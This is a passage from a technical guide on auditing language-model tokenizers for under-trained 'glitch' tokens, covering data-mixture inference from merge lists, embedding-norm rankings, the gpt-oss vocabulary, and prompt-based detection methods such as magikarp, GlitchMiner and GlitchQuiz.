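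The list will include some useful tokens. For example, the word "MERCHANTABILITY" occurs in the warranty disclaimers of most open-source licences, so it appears in a huge number of repositories. But if an auditor groups identical passages so that copied spam counts only once, the word seems to come from only a handful of texts. The token is still useful because anyone who pastes a source file into a chatbot may include the licence. The auditor should check the token's count after the developers have removed duplicate text from the model's data, since this step could make the word rare.

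Programming keywords cause a different false alarm. If the auditor counts websites, nearly every keyword may seem to come from GitHub, because the developers downloaded most of their code there. Counting programming languages is little better, because a keyword such as "elif" belongs to only a few of them. Counting repositories makes more sense. Chizhov and colleagues found that it identified clearly under-trained tokens better than counting programming languages did. They advise against using language counts for ordinary text.

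Small human languages are the most serious case because a few sites may publish most of their text. If one newspaper accounts for 60% of a language's text, an ordinary word spread across sites in the same proportions cannot have an effective number above 1 / 0.6², or about 2.8. A fixed minimum of 20 would reject the language's whole vocabulary, and removing those tokens would make its text take more tokens and more compute to process. The auditor can avoid this by dividing a token's effective number by that of all text in the same language. An ordinary word then scores near 1, while a string from one page scores much lower if the language has a reasonable number of pages.

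A concentrated token also isn't necessarily broken. GPT-2, for instance, may have learned to ignore the garbled archive.org string. A token concentrated in the tokenizer's data will become rare if the model's data leaves out that source. If the concentration is in the model's data, the model has seen the token in a narrow range of contexts. Only a test of the model can show whether this causes errors.

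### When the data is secret

Most companies do not publish their training data, but the order of a tokenizer's merge rules contains information about it. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this order to estimate how much of the tokenizer's training text came from each language or type of source. The method works because each merge joined the pair that was most frequent after all the earlier merges.

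In this example, which uses invented numbers, a tokenizer's training text is a mixture of English prose and program code, and α is the share of code. The auditor counts three pairs in samples of each.

| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| space + space | 1 | 40 |
| t + h | 25 | 5 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 30 |

If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, they must have been at least as frequent as "th" in the mixture:

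1(1 − α) + 40α ≥ 25(1 − α) + 5α

This gives α ≥ 0.41. If the tokenizer next merged "t" and "h" rather than the semicolon and line break, then 25(1 − α) + 5α ≥ 30α, so α ≤ 0.5. These two merges place the share of code between 41% and 50%. Comparing each of the thousands of later merges with every pair not chosen at that step narrows the range.

With real data, the inequalities contradict each other slightly because the auditor's samples are not the original text. Hayase and colleagues therefore allowed the inequalities to be violated and used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares with the smallest total violation. They tested this on 100 tokenizers per setting, which they had trained on known mixtures. The errors below are converted from their average log squared error.

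| Mixture | Typical error per category, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 human languages | 0.015 |
| 10 programming languages | 0.07 |
| 5 types of source (web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers, code) | 1.3 |
| 10 human languages, character-based tokenizer | 0.9 |
| 10 human languages, tokenizer trained on web text but pairs counted in Wikipedia | 1.7 |

Random guessing among 10 languages gives an error of about 12 points, so even the last row is informative. But that row is over 100 times worse than the first, and its conditions are closer to those of an outsider who has to guess what a company's web text looked like. Leaving out some of the mixture's languages also increased the errors, though the estimates remained much better than chance.

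The method's estimates for commercial tokenizers put code at 62.6% of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, which fits the many pieces of variable names in its vocabulary, cl100k. Non-English text was an estimated 39.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 3.2% for GPT-3.5. These broad results are plausible because languages and code have very different token pairs, and because they agree with what OpenAI has disclosed about the models.

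The estimates for types of English text are less reliable. Hayase and colleagues inferred that books made up 15.4% of the text for GPT-2's tokenizer, although OpenAI had collected web pages linked from Reddit. The researchers suggest that those pages included many books. Alternatively, pages recommended on Reddit may be better edited than the general web text used for comparison, so the method classified some of them as books.

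For Meta's first LLaMA model, the method estimated that the tokenizer's training data was 23.1% books and 11.3% web text. Meta reported 4.5% books and 82% web text for the model's training data. The gap is far larger than the errors in the controlled tests, so Hayase and colleagues think Meta trained the tokenizer and the model on different text. If so, LLaMA had the kind of mismatch that produces under-trained tokens. The method cannot confirm this alone, because it estimates only the tokenizer's data.

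The method needs a good reconstruction of the pre-tokenisation rules, although Hayase and colleagues found the important ones easy to guess from the vocabulary. An auditor also has to clean the merge list. The Llama, Gemma and Mistral files contain redundant merge rules that a conversion program added, and Gemma's list starts with 1,395 merges of line breaks, tabs and spaces that someone apparently inserted by hand. The researchers removed all of these because they don't reflect frequencies in the data.

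The result gives percentages for broad categories, which would not reveal a single Java file or spam campaign. The size of the violations may be more useful for finding such sources. A merge that came much earlier than the estimated mixture can explain was probably over-represented in the tokenizer's text, so an auditor could treat the merges with the largest violations as suspect. Hayase and colleagues did not test this use, and they analysed at most the first 30,000 merges, while many junk tokens come later. The estimate of polluted pages based on GPT-4o's token IDs was an attempt to infer such details from a single token's position, with much weaker support.

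Companies could make this type of outside audit harder by withholding the merge list and renumbering their tokens before training the model. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) treats the merge list as a security risk because it can leak information about training data, and considers a vocabulary without it harder to exploit. Withholding the list alone would hide little, because token IDs usually follow the order in which tokens were created, and Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone can rebuild the list from a vocabulary sorted that way.

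## Using the model's weights to rank suspect tokens

Many companies that keep their training data secret still publish their models' weights. The embedding matrices contain traces of how much training each token received, and an auditor can use these to rank every token in the vocabulary by how suspect it is. The method comes from Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp*, and they released software for it called magikarp. The auditor needs only the embedding matrices and doesn't have to run the model. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) downloaded only these matrices, 4.9 GB in total, for the 2026 open model MiniMax-M3.1-Flash.

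### The two indicators

If the embeddings are untied, the indicator is the length (or norm) of the token's input vector *x*ᵢ:

‖xᵢ‖ = √(xᵢ₁² + xᵢ₂² + … )

The shortest vectors are the most suspicious, because weight decay usually shrinks the input vectors of unseen tokens.

With tied embeddings, the vectors of unseen tokens don't shrink in this way but move in a common direction, which the auditor can find by averaging the output vectors of *n* tokens that the model certainly never saw:

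u_ref = (1/n) Σ uᵣ

The indicator is then the cosine distance of each token's output vector from this average:

dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

A distance of 0 means the same direction, 1 means a right angle and 2 means the opposite direction. The tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious.

In an example untied model with two-dimensional vectors, the two dummy entries have output vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), which average to (2, 0). The table gives both indicators for three other invented tokens.

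| Token | Input vector | Length | Output vector | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (−3, 4) | 1 + 6/10 = 1.6 |
| Junk string | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | (4, 3) | 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 |
| Start-of-text marker | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | (12, 5) | 1 − 24/26 = 0.08 |

Both indicators flag the junk string, but only the output distance flags the start-of-text marker. The marker's input vector is well trained because it often appears in the model's input, but its output vector resembles those of unused tokens because the model never has to predict it. For untied models, Land and Bartolo therefore rank tokens by the length of their input vectors but also calculate the output distances.

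The common word and the junk string both have output vectors of length 5, so only direction distinguishes them. Real models show a similar pattern. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 979 tokens with input vectors close to zero and found that 92% had output vectors at least 0.3 times as long as the vocabulary's median.

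In some models, such as Gemma, all the output vectors point in similar directions, which could make the distances between them less informative. Land and Bartolo tried to correct for this by subtracting the average vector of the whole vocabulary, or by removing the direction in which the vectors vary most. For Gemma 2B, the uncorrected distance led to 3,161 confirmed tokens, the first correction to 3,310 and the second to 2,889. Neither correction was consistently better than the uncorrected distance across models, so they used the uncorrected distance.

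The indicators produce a ranking but no natural cut-off. In most models, a histogram of the scores has a small separate peak near zero, and the tokens in that peak are the obvious ones to test. Land and Bartolo tested the top 2% but left out partial UTF-8 and unreachable tokens, because they could not easily write prompts for them.

### Choosing the reference tokens

Padding rows beyond the end of the vocabulary are usually the best references, because no text can produce them. The dead byte values, such as F5 to FF, also work if the vocabulary includes them. When Chizhov and colleagues ran the magikarp software on three code models, they used reserved "unused" entries for CodeGemma, padding rows for Qwen2.5 Coder and a documented set of unused tokens for StarCoder2. Developers can also create references in advance by adding dummy entries to the vocabulary and keeping them out of the training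 data.

A token's name isn't enough to show that it went unused in training. Markers such as the one for masked words often did occur in training, and including one would pull the average towards ordinary tokens. Developers may also have overwritten unused rows. MiniCPM5-2B, another 2026 model, has 478 reserved tokens whose input vectors are all exactly zero and whose output vectors are all identical. This suggests that someone set them by hand, so their direction may not match that of tokens the model never saw. A vector of zeros has no direction, so its cosine distance is undefined.

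As a precaution, the auditor can drop any reference whose output vector lies far from the average of the others, since unseen tokens in the same model should have similar output vectors. It also helps to leave the dead bytes out of the average and check that they rank near the top of the list of suspects.

### Checks against known training data

Land and Bartolo tested the ranking directly on OLMo v1.7, because its developers could supply the number of times each token appeared in the first pass through the training data. All the indicators correlated strongly with these counts over about ten orders of magnitude, from tokens that hardly occurred to the most common ones, although the method was meant only to find the rarest.

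They also ran the prompt test on 49,575 tokens, almost the entire vocabulary, and 191 failed. Of these, 175 were among the 993 tokens with the shortest input vectors, so testing only that 2% of the vocabulary would have found 92% of the failures. The failure rate was 17.6% in this group and 0.03% in the rest (16 of 48,582). However, 818 of the 993 passed, so a token in this group isn't necessarily broken. The tokens with the very lowest scores all failed.

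Liu and colleagues provide a separate check on OLMoE-1B-7B, a related model with public training data. Its input matrix has 251 vectors shorter than one millionth. Weight decay over the model's roughly 1.22 million training steps would shrink a vector by a factor of about exp(26) to exp(27), so a vector with an initial length of about 1 would end at 2 to 5 trillionths. Of the 251 vectors, 250 had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths.

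None of the 251 tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. That is weak evidence by itself, since the sample was only about 1/14,000 of the 5.13 trillion tokens used in training. The vectors' lengths are stronger evidence, because a vector that received updates would be unlikely to end at the length that decay alone predicts. The remaining vector was about 200,000 times longer than the others, which could mean that its token occurred a few times.

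### Models where length is unreliable

In Pythia, GPT-NeoX and the first version of OLMo, the input vectors of unseen tokens keep their starting lengths. These vectors started short in Pythia and GPT-NeoX, and Land and Bartolo found that a low length was still a good predictor in those models, even though it was not close to zero. *Fishing for Magikarp* concludes that the output distance is needed for the first OLMo, although its embeddings are untied.

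Developers often don't document these settings. An auditor who doesn't know them can plot a histogram of input embedding lengths and mark the padding rows and dead bytes on it. If those rows are clearly shorter than the others, length can be used to rank suspect tokens. If they are mixed in with ordinary tokens, the output distance is the better choice.

Vector length is a poor way to rank suspect tokens in models with tied embeddings. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) reports that of 97 GPT-2 tokens that had failed magikarp's prompt test, only 50 had vectors among the shortest 10%. In Gemma 4, which also has tied embeddings, all the vectors have the same length by design, so sorting by length would be meaningless.

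### Results from 2026 models

Zhang, Tong and colleagues measured the input vectors of four recent models, using padding rows or reserved tokens to show what an unseen token's vector looks like.

| Model | Unused rows | Median length, unused rows | Median length, ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 243 | 0.228 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 243 | 0.199 | 0.89 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 3 | 0.019 | 1.60 |
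| MiniCPM5-2B | 478 | 0 | 0.81 |

Each model needs its own baseline, because a fixed cut-off such as 0.1 would find the unused rows in MiniMax but miss all of those in the two Qwen models.

Among the single-byte tokens, the researchers found that exactly 13 of the 128 non-ASCII bytes had far shorter vectors than ordinary tokens in all four models, and these were the 13 dead values. The bytes F1, F2 and F3 are legal but so rare that they did not occur in the researchers' 540 MB sample of public text. Their vectors in Qwen3.8-27B had lengths of 0.70 to 0.95, so they almost certainly occurred in its training data. Counting bytes in a small sample would have wrongly listed them as absent.

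In Qwen3.8-27B, Quemy counted 1,224 rows shorter than a quarter of the median length, which is about the length of the padding rows. Subtracting the 243 padding rows gives a rough estimate of 980 entries that the model never saw in training. Complete absence from training can therefore explain only about 3% of the 29,451 glitch tokens that *GlitchPatch* counted for this model.

Liu and colleagues searched 291 public model repositories for reachable tokens whose input vectors are shorter than one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones. Many were useful strings, including Telugu and Basque word pieces in Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1. The ranking flags these tokens as suspect, but someone adapting a model to one of these languages would need them.

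These vectors can also disrupt further training of models with gated layers, which carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next. In these models, a near-zero vector can produce a gradient so large that its square exceeds the largest number a 32-bit format can hold. Common training software then multiplies every gradient in the batch by zero and reports no error. This happened on about 20% of steps when Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text. The length check is therefore worth running before fine-tuning a gated model.

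### Length as a measure of frequency

In newer models, an auditor can estimate a token's frequency from its length only roughly, and sometimes not at all, though the OLMo results might suggest a closer relationship. Zhang, Tong and colleagues compared token lengths in Qwen3.8-27B with frequencies in their public sample, which they weighted to resemble a plausible training mixture. The median length rose from 0.78 for tokens that each appeared about once per 180 million tokens to 1.11 for those that appeared about once per 5,600, then fell to 1.05 for the most common tokens.

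A roughly 30,000-fold difference in frequency thus changed the length by less than half, and even the rarest of these tokens had more than three times the length of the padding. Length separates unseen tokens from the rest much better than it separates rare tokens from common ones.

The researchers also tried to estimate the frequency of the legal non-ASCII bytes from their lengths. The typical estimate was within about 12% of the sample-based figure for MiniMax and within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, the typical estimate was 50 to 60 times too low, because length starts to fall at a lower frequency in those models. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary, so the frequency at which length starts to fall depends on the model and not on the tokenizer.

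Quemy compared the length of each token's vector with the token's count in WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. A positive correlation in the table means that common tokens tend to have longer vectors.

| Model | Embeddings | Rows below half the median length | Correlation of length with count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | untied | 1,208 | +0.50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | untied | 3,924 | +0.39 |
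| GLM-4.7 | untied | 1,599 | +0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | untied | 1,235 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | tied | 0 | −0.01 |
| GPT-2 | tied | 0 | −0.46 |

Most of these vocabularies are multilingual, and WikiText-103 contains only 25% to 44% of the tokens in the five newer ones, so the correlations leave out most of the rare entries. Even so, the shortest vectors in DeepSeek-V4-Pro tend to belong to frequent tokens, the opposite of what the simple rule predicts. Quemy also compared the final weights of two small Pythia models with their initial weights and found that the shortest 10% of vectors had moved as far from their starting directions as the others. Many short vectors therefore belong to tokens that did receive training.

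### The gpt-oss vocabulary

OpenAI's gpt-oss models inherited GPT-4o's vocabulary, so their public weights contain a vector for each of the Chinese spam tokens. In September 2025, an independent researcher plotted the lengths of the embedding vectors, probably from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. About 936 vectors formed a separate group with lengths of around 2. They belonged to reserved special tokens, some single bytes (including the unused values F5 to FF), and one odd entry, token 20373.

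This token contains the bytes BE B3 E9 97 A8. It is probably a fragment of 澳门, the Chinese name for Macau, which is E6 BE B3 E9 97 A8 in UTF-8, with the first byte missing. This explanation is simpler than the researcher's suggestion that the token might mix two text encodings.

The longest vectors among English tokens belong to " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7) and "ocode" (235.1). The last is probably the second half of " pseudocode", which shows that a fragment can be well trained if the tokenizer uses it regularly.

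Among non-English tokens, many of the longest vectors belong to words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, such as "гылара" (length 213.8) and a word for the coronavirus (198.9). Others belong to Armenian and Thai strings and to many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography sites, such as 天天好彩票 (206.6), roughly "good lottery every day". All of these vectors are about a hundred times as long as those of the unused tokens.

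The researcher then asked several OpenAI models to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest vectors and to name their language, four times per token. Claude 4, which served as a control, always answered correctly. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 answered correctly all four times for 18 and never for 19. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 10 and 26.

A correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in training, because an unseen token's input vector contains no information about its meaning. The researcher concluded that the training text for both GPT-5 and gpt-oss included phrases from adult websites. The models also did better on phrases with more search results on GitHub (a correlation of 0.448). Some repositories there contain spam, while others list phrases for moderators to block, so a model could have learned a phrase from a blocklist. The researcher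 treated the GitHub result as weak evidence, since phrases that are common on GitHub may be common elsewhere.

A model can fail to copy a token even when it has partly learned the token's meaning. When the researcher asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

A commenter objected that many factors affect a vector's length, and that only controlled training experiments could separate them. The commenter also noted that treating short vectors as a sign of unused tokens assumes untied embeddings and weight decay on the input matrix. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows that the embeddings are untied. It lists 1.16 billion values for the input and output embeddings together, enough for two separate matrices, since one matrix with 201,088 tokens and 2,880-dimensional vectors has about 579 million.

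Identifying the short group doesn't depend on weight decay either, since the group contains dead bytes that valid text cannot produce. Decay matters more for another of the researcher's ideas, estimating the number of training steps from the group's average length.

The objection is much stronger for the longest vectors. The researcher suggested that words such as " code" and " accordingly" have long vectors because training ended with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. This is possible, but the lengths alone aren't enough to distinguish it from other explanations.

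### Did the models train on the spam?

GPT-4o may have spam tokens because OpenAI built the tokenizer from uncleaned text, then removed the spam before training the model. Alternatively, the spam may have stayed in the model's training data. One commenter favoured the first explanation, arguing that if OpenAI had trained on so much Chinese spam, people would have seen its models produce more of it.

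For gpt-oss, the vector lengths are evidence against complete removal. If OpenAI had deleted every copy of these phrases, their tokens would have the same training history as the reserved tokens, and their vectors should be in the group with lengths around 2. According to the researcher's description, that group contains no spam phrases.

A filter that caught most spam pages but missed a few could still explain why the model failed all four attempts on 26 of the 49 listed tokens, even though all of them had unusually long vectors. But a model might also learn little from a large amount of spam if the pages were mostly lists of search terms that didn't explain what the phrases mean.

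Vector length can't distinguish between these explanations, because a long vector doesn't reliably indicate that a token occurred often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has untied embeddings, like gpt-oss, and its longer vectors tend to belong to rarer tokens. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that many of the longest output vectors in GPT-2 belong to rare tokens, including known glitch tokens. The weights also combine the effects of pre-training and later fine-tuning, so they don't show when a phrase appeared in training.

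The result also applies only to gpt-oss. OpenAI may have filtered GPT-4o's data differently, so the commenter's guess could still be right for that model. According to the model card, OpenAI reused a harmful-content filter from GPT-4o, but that filter was meant to remove dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear material, not lottery advertisements.

An auditor could also use the output matrix of gpt-oss to average the output vectors of the reserved tokens and measure how far each spam token's vector is from that average. A short distance would suggest that the model rarely had to predict the token, which would favour partial removal.

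## Confirming suspects by prompting the model

Many of the suspect tokens ranked highly from the model's weights work normally. To find the ones that cause trouble, an auditor has to run the model on them, usually by asking it to repeat each token exactly.

### Three repetitive prompts

Land and Bartolo wrote three prompts that make copying a suspect token as easy as possible. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly, gives 19 examples that all contain the token, and leaves the twentieth output blank. The second shows an assistant quoting a made-up word at the start of its explanation, then asks about the suspect token. The third consists of the token repeated several times. All three work with base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants.

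After each prompt the model writes three tokens. The researchers confirm a suspect token as faulty if its highest probability across these nine positions is below 1%. The prompts use different quotation marks and spacing because a model may produce the same word without its leading space, or join a quotation mark to a token that starts with punctuation. A working token that fails one prompt for either reason should pass another.

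The 1% limit is strict, so a token whose highest probability is 3% passes the test even though the model would still output a different token nearly every time. Repetition in the prompt also helps weak tokens pass, since the right answer appears many times before the model has to produce it. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that some of the tokens they cleared can still cause errors.

The test can also fail tokens that work. Some markers occur only in the input, so the model never learned to write them. A model with a strong preference for English may translate a foreign word instead of copying it. And because the test measures the probability of one token ID, a token also fails if the model writes the correct string with smaller tokens.

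Ranking the tokens first saves a lot of work. With three prompts each, testing all 49,575 of OLMo's testable tokens takes about 149,000 runs. The 993 top-ranked tokens need only about 3,000 runs, 2% of the total, and included 92% of the failures. But a fixed 2% list is too short for a model with many bad tokens, such as Qwen1.5 32B. An auditor can instead work down the ranking in batches until failures become rare.

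### Searching with fewer queries

Three other methods from 2024 search for glitch tokens without prompting the model about every token in its vocabulary. Their results come from models that are now several generations old, so the ideas are more useful today than the scores.

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links tokens with similar vectors into a network and divides it into closely connected groups with the Leiden clustering algorithm. It then uses repeated statistical tests to narrow the groups down to likely glitch tokens. Compared with testing every token, GlitchHunter needed 73% fewer queries and took 80% less time. Up to 99.4% of the tokens it flagged were glitch tokens (precision), but on average it found only 63.2% of all glitch tokens (recall).

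*GlitchProber* (2024) detects glitch tokens using values the model computes internally as it processes each token. It first prompts the model with a small sample of the vocabulary to find examples of glitch and normal tokens. It then records the hidden states and attention outputs for these examples and compresses them with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. Finally, it trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups and applies it to the rest of the vocabulary. The model still has to process every token, but it doesn't have to write an answer to each one. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 across five models. GlitchHunter's figures would give an F1 score of at most about 0.77, but the two studies used different models and tests.

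Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat a token, supply the start of the answer, and calculate the entropy of its next prediction:

H(t) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

If the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If it spreads the probability evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is 4.6. Calculating the entropy for the whole vocabulary would take one run per token, so GlitchMiner estimates most of the values.

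It starts from one token, *c*, and calculates both its entropy and the gradient, which shows how the entropy would change if the token's input vector moved slightly. It then estimates the entropy of the 32 tokens with the nearest vectors:

Ĥ(t) = H(c) + ∇H(c) · (xₜ − x_c)

Suppose the entropy at *c* is 2.0 and the gradient is (3, −1). A neighbour whose vector differs by (0.2, 0.1) gets an estimate of 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 2.5, and one that differs by (−0.1, 0.3) gets 1.4. GlitchMiner prompts the model with the eight neighbours with the highest estimates. It counts a token as a glitch token only if the model's most probable answer is wrong for all three wordings of the request. The tested token with the highest measured entropy becomes the next starting point. The estimate is reliable only for small differences, and the search generally found fewer glitch tokens when the researchers enlarged the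 neighbourhood.

The table shows how many glitch tokens each method had found after 2,000 tests. The magikarp column refers to the software that ranks tokens by their embedding vectors.

| Model | GlitchHunter | magikarp | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79 | 918 | 976 |
| Average of ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

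GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens than magikarp on average, but much of its advantage came from a few models such as Llama 2. In Llama 3.1, magikarp's simple ranking was ahead after 1,000 tests, with 664 glitch tokens to GlitchMiner's 568. GlitchHunter found an average of 41 after 1,000 tests and 83 after 2,000, as it would if the tokens were in no useful order. That may be partly because GlitchHunter produces groups of suspects, while this comparison needs a ranked list.

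Searching for uncertainty can also miss tokens that a model confidently gets wrong. In 2023, ChatGPT reliably returned " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", and a model that puts most of its probability on one wrong word has low entropy.

Wu and colleagues had already reported the same averages in a November 2024 preprint. Testing every vocabulary entry has since become more practical, and *GlitchPatch* tested all entries in ten models.

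### GlitchQuiz and its much higher rates

The three tasks in *GlitchPatch* (repetition, spelling and counting characters) come from a test called GlitchQuiz. Tang, Qi and colleagues presented it in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Li and colleagues had used the same tasks in 2024, and GlitchQuiz added more ways of wording them.

If a token counts as a glitch token when it fails at least one task, glitch tokens make up between 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (Mistral 7B) of each vocabulary. *Fishing for Magikarp* usually found 0.1% to 1%. No model appears in both sets of results, but Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related and have vocabularies of the same size, so the table compares them under increasingly broad definitions. The second row comes from Wu and colleagues.

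| What counts as a failure | Tokens tested | Failures | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below 1% in all three repetition prompts (Llama 3) | 2,540 | 556 | 0.4% |
| Most probable answer wrong in all three repetition prompts (Llama 3.1) | 2,000 | 1,164 | at least 0.9% |
| Wrong answer to one repetition prompt (Llama 3.1) | all 128,256 | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Wrong repetition or spelling (Llama 3.1) | all 128,256 | 16,579 | 12.9% |
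| Wrong repetition, spelling or length (Llama 3.1) | all 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.2% |

Adding the spelling and length tasks nearly doubles the count, from 11,733 to 22,026. But the repetition task alone accounts for most of the difference between 0.4% and 17.2%. Across the ten models, 6.8% to 9.6% of the vocabulary failed it.

One reason is that Land and Bartolo tested only the top 2% of tokens, so they could not have reported more than 2% of a vocabulary. In OLMo, however, they tested nearly all the tokens and only 0.4% failed, so this limit doesn't explain everything.

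The pass mark also affects how many tokens fail. Of the 2,000 Llama 3.1 tokens that magikarp ranked most suspicious, 47% failed the rule that the right token must be the most probable answer. Of the 2,540 most suspicious tokens in Llama 3, 22% failed the 1% rule. The models and prompts differed, but the gap is what one would expect from a stricter pass mark.

The number of attempts probably has a larger effect. A token had three chances to pass in the older tests but only one in GlitchQuiz's repetition task, where the answer must match the string byte for byte. The instruction in *GlitchPatch* is to repeat the string, with no examples to copy. A model might drop a space, treat a punctuation mark as part of the instruction, or complete a word fragment, as ChatGPT did in 2023 when it turned "bsite" into "website". All of these count as failures, although the last one suggests that the model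 recognised the token.

*GlitchPatch* also includes partial UTF-8 tokens, which the older tests left out. When a token's bytes cannot form any text, the model has to list and count the bytes. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 partial tokens, so they can account for at most about a tenth of its 11,733 repetition failures. The published counts don't show how much each of the other differences contributes.

Earlier figures can also be ambiguous about which tasks they cover. Li and colleagues reported 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 entries in three vocabularies, or 4.3%. They say in their introduction that these tokens failed the repetition task, but in describing their method they count a token that fails any of three tasks. An auditor who reports a rate should therefore state the tasks, the number of attempts, the pass mark and the tokens left out.

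### Does a wrong letter count show a broken token?

Between 15% and 29% of the tokens flagged in each model failed only the length task, so the model had repeated and spelled these strings correctly. A model that can spell a word but gives the wrong number of letters has the information about the token and has miscounted.

Results from larger models support this interpretation. The two Llama models have the same vocabulary, and the two Gemma 4 models have vocabularies of the same size.

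| Model | Failed repetition | Failed only the length task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11,733 | 5,447 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10,049 | 2,390 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 23,464 | 13,135 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21,740 | 6,485 |

In the larger Llama model, repetition failures were 14% lower and length-only failures were 56% lower. For Gemma, the differences were 7% and 51%. If the length-only failures came mainly from badly trained tokens, the two kinds of failure would probably fall at more similar rates.

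*GlitchPatch* argues that the length errors are largely specific to certain tokens, because the models counted correctly for at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary. But many tokens are short, and four letters are easier to count than fourteen. A model that is generally weak at counting could pass most of the vocabulary and still fail on the longer tokens. Comparing failure rates among tokens of the same length would be a better test.

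The repair results give some evidence on the other side. After the researchers replaced flagged tokens with combinations of other tokens, Llama 3.1 8B passed all three tasks for about 90% of the tokens that had failed only on length, a figure derived from the counts under the different definitions. So how the tokenizer divides a string affects the counting. However, shorter pieces may make any word easier to count, and the researchers chose each combination partly because it did well on similar questions.

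A length error alone is weak evidence of an under-trained token, so it is safer to count such errors separately. They may still matter in programs that ask a model to enforce a character limit, but replacing the tokenizer would not be a sensible first fix.

Flagged tokens are mostly rare in ordinary use, so the high GlitchQuiz rates don't mean that one word in seven is dangerous. *GlitchPatch* reports that only 1.9% of the questions in four standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming contained a flagged token. The share was 7.6% in programming tasks.

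The tokens caused far more trouble when a task depended on them. The researchers sampled 2,000 flagged tokens in each of five models and used them in copying tasks, program code and questions about named things. For 70.7% of the tokens, the model failed at least one of the three tasks. Running the same tasks with tokens that passed GlitchQuiz would show how much of this failure rate is due to the tokens rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

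### The same string in other tokens

A wrong answer can come from a faulty token, an unclear prompt, an unfamiliar name, a content filter or a general weakness of the model. An auditor can distinguish a token fault from most of the other causes by giving the model the same string split into different tokens.

Confirming a suspect is straightforward with an open model because the auditor can send token IDs directly. The auditor first puts the suspect ID into the prompt and records the answer, then replaces it with the IDs of smaller tokens that decode to the same bytes, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Both runs use the same text, so if the model fails with the original token but succeeds with the smaller ones, the original token is at fault.

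If the model fails both times, the result is less clear. The string may be hard to copy, or the pieces may also be bad tokens. The new split can also cause an error. In Qwen3.8-27B, the ordinary word "Infrastructure" passed GlitchQuiz as one token but failed as three. The auditor should therefore split some healthy tokens in the same way and see how many fail.

*GlitchPatch* reports this comparison on a large scale. In three models, the researchers replaced each flagged token with the two pieces that BPE had merged to form it, even if a piece was itself flagged. Between 38% and 44% of the tokens then passed all three tasks. Using single characters or bytes instead raised this to between 48% and 54%. The failures that these replacements fixed depended at least partly on the choice of tokens. The remaining failures could have any of the causes above.

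An auditor who inserts a suspect token into a prompt as text has to run the complete prompt through the tokenizer and check that the token's ID appears in the result. A space or quotation mark before the string can make the tokenizer encode it as several harmless tokens, and the auditor may then clear a token that the model never received.

### Testing closed models

If a company does not release a model's weights, outside auditors cannot rank its tokens, send IDs directly or use methods such as GlitchMiner that need gradients. They can still test suspects found elsewhere. They can look for long fragments and odd strings in a published tokenizer, or rank tokens using an open model with the same vocabulary. For OpenAI models that use o200k, for example, they could start with tokens that look under-trained in gpt-oss.

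Land and Bartolo tested closed models by asking them to reformat a Python list named "passwords", which had several strings on each line, so that each string was on its own line. They included a warning that any change to the values would break the program. They found that this prompt caused fewer false alarms than other wordings, presumably because programmers have an obvious reason to copy odd strings exactly.

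They put a short label in front of some suspect tokens, such as the name of the model where they found the token. The label showed where each string came from and kept it from starting with a space, which models often drop after a quotation mark even when the token is normal.

The same test can give clues about a model's origin. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This was consistent with a confirmed leak of an early version, which had suggested that Mistral built the model from Llama 2 70B.

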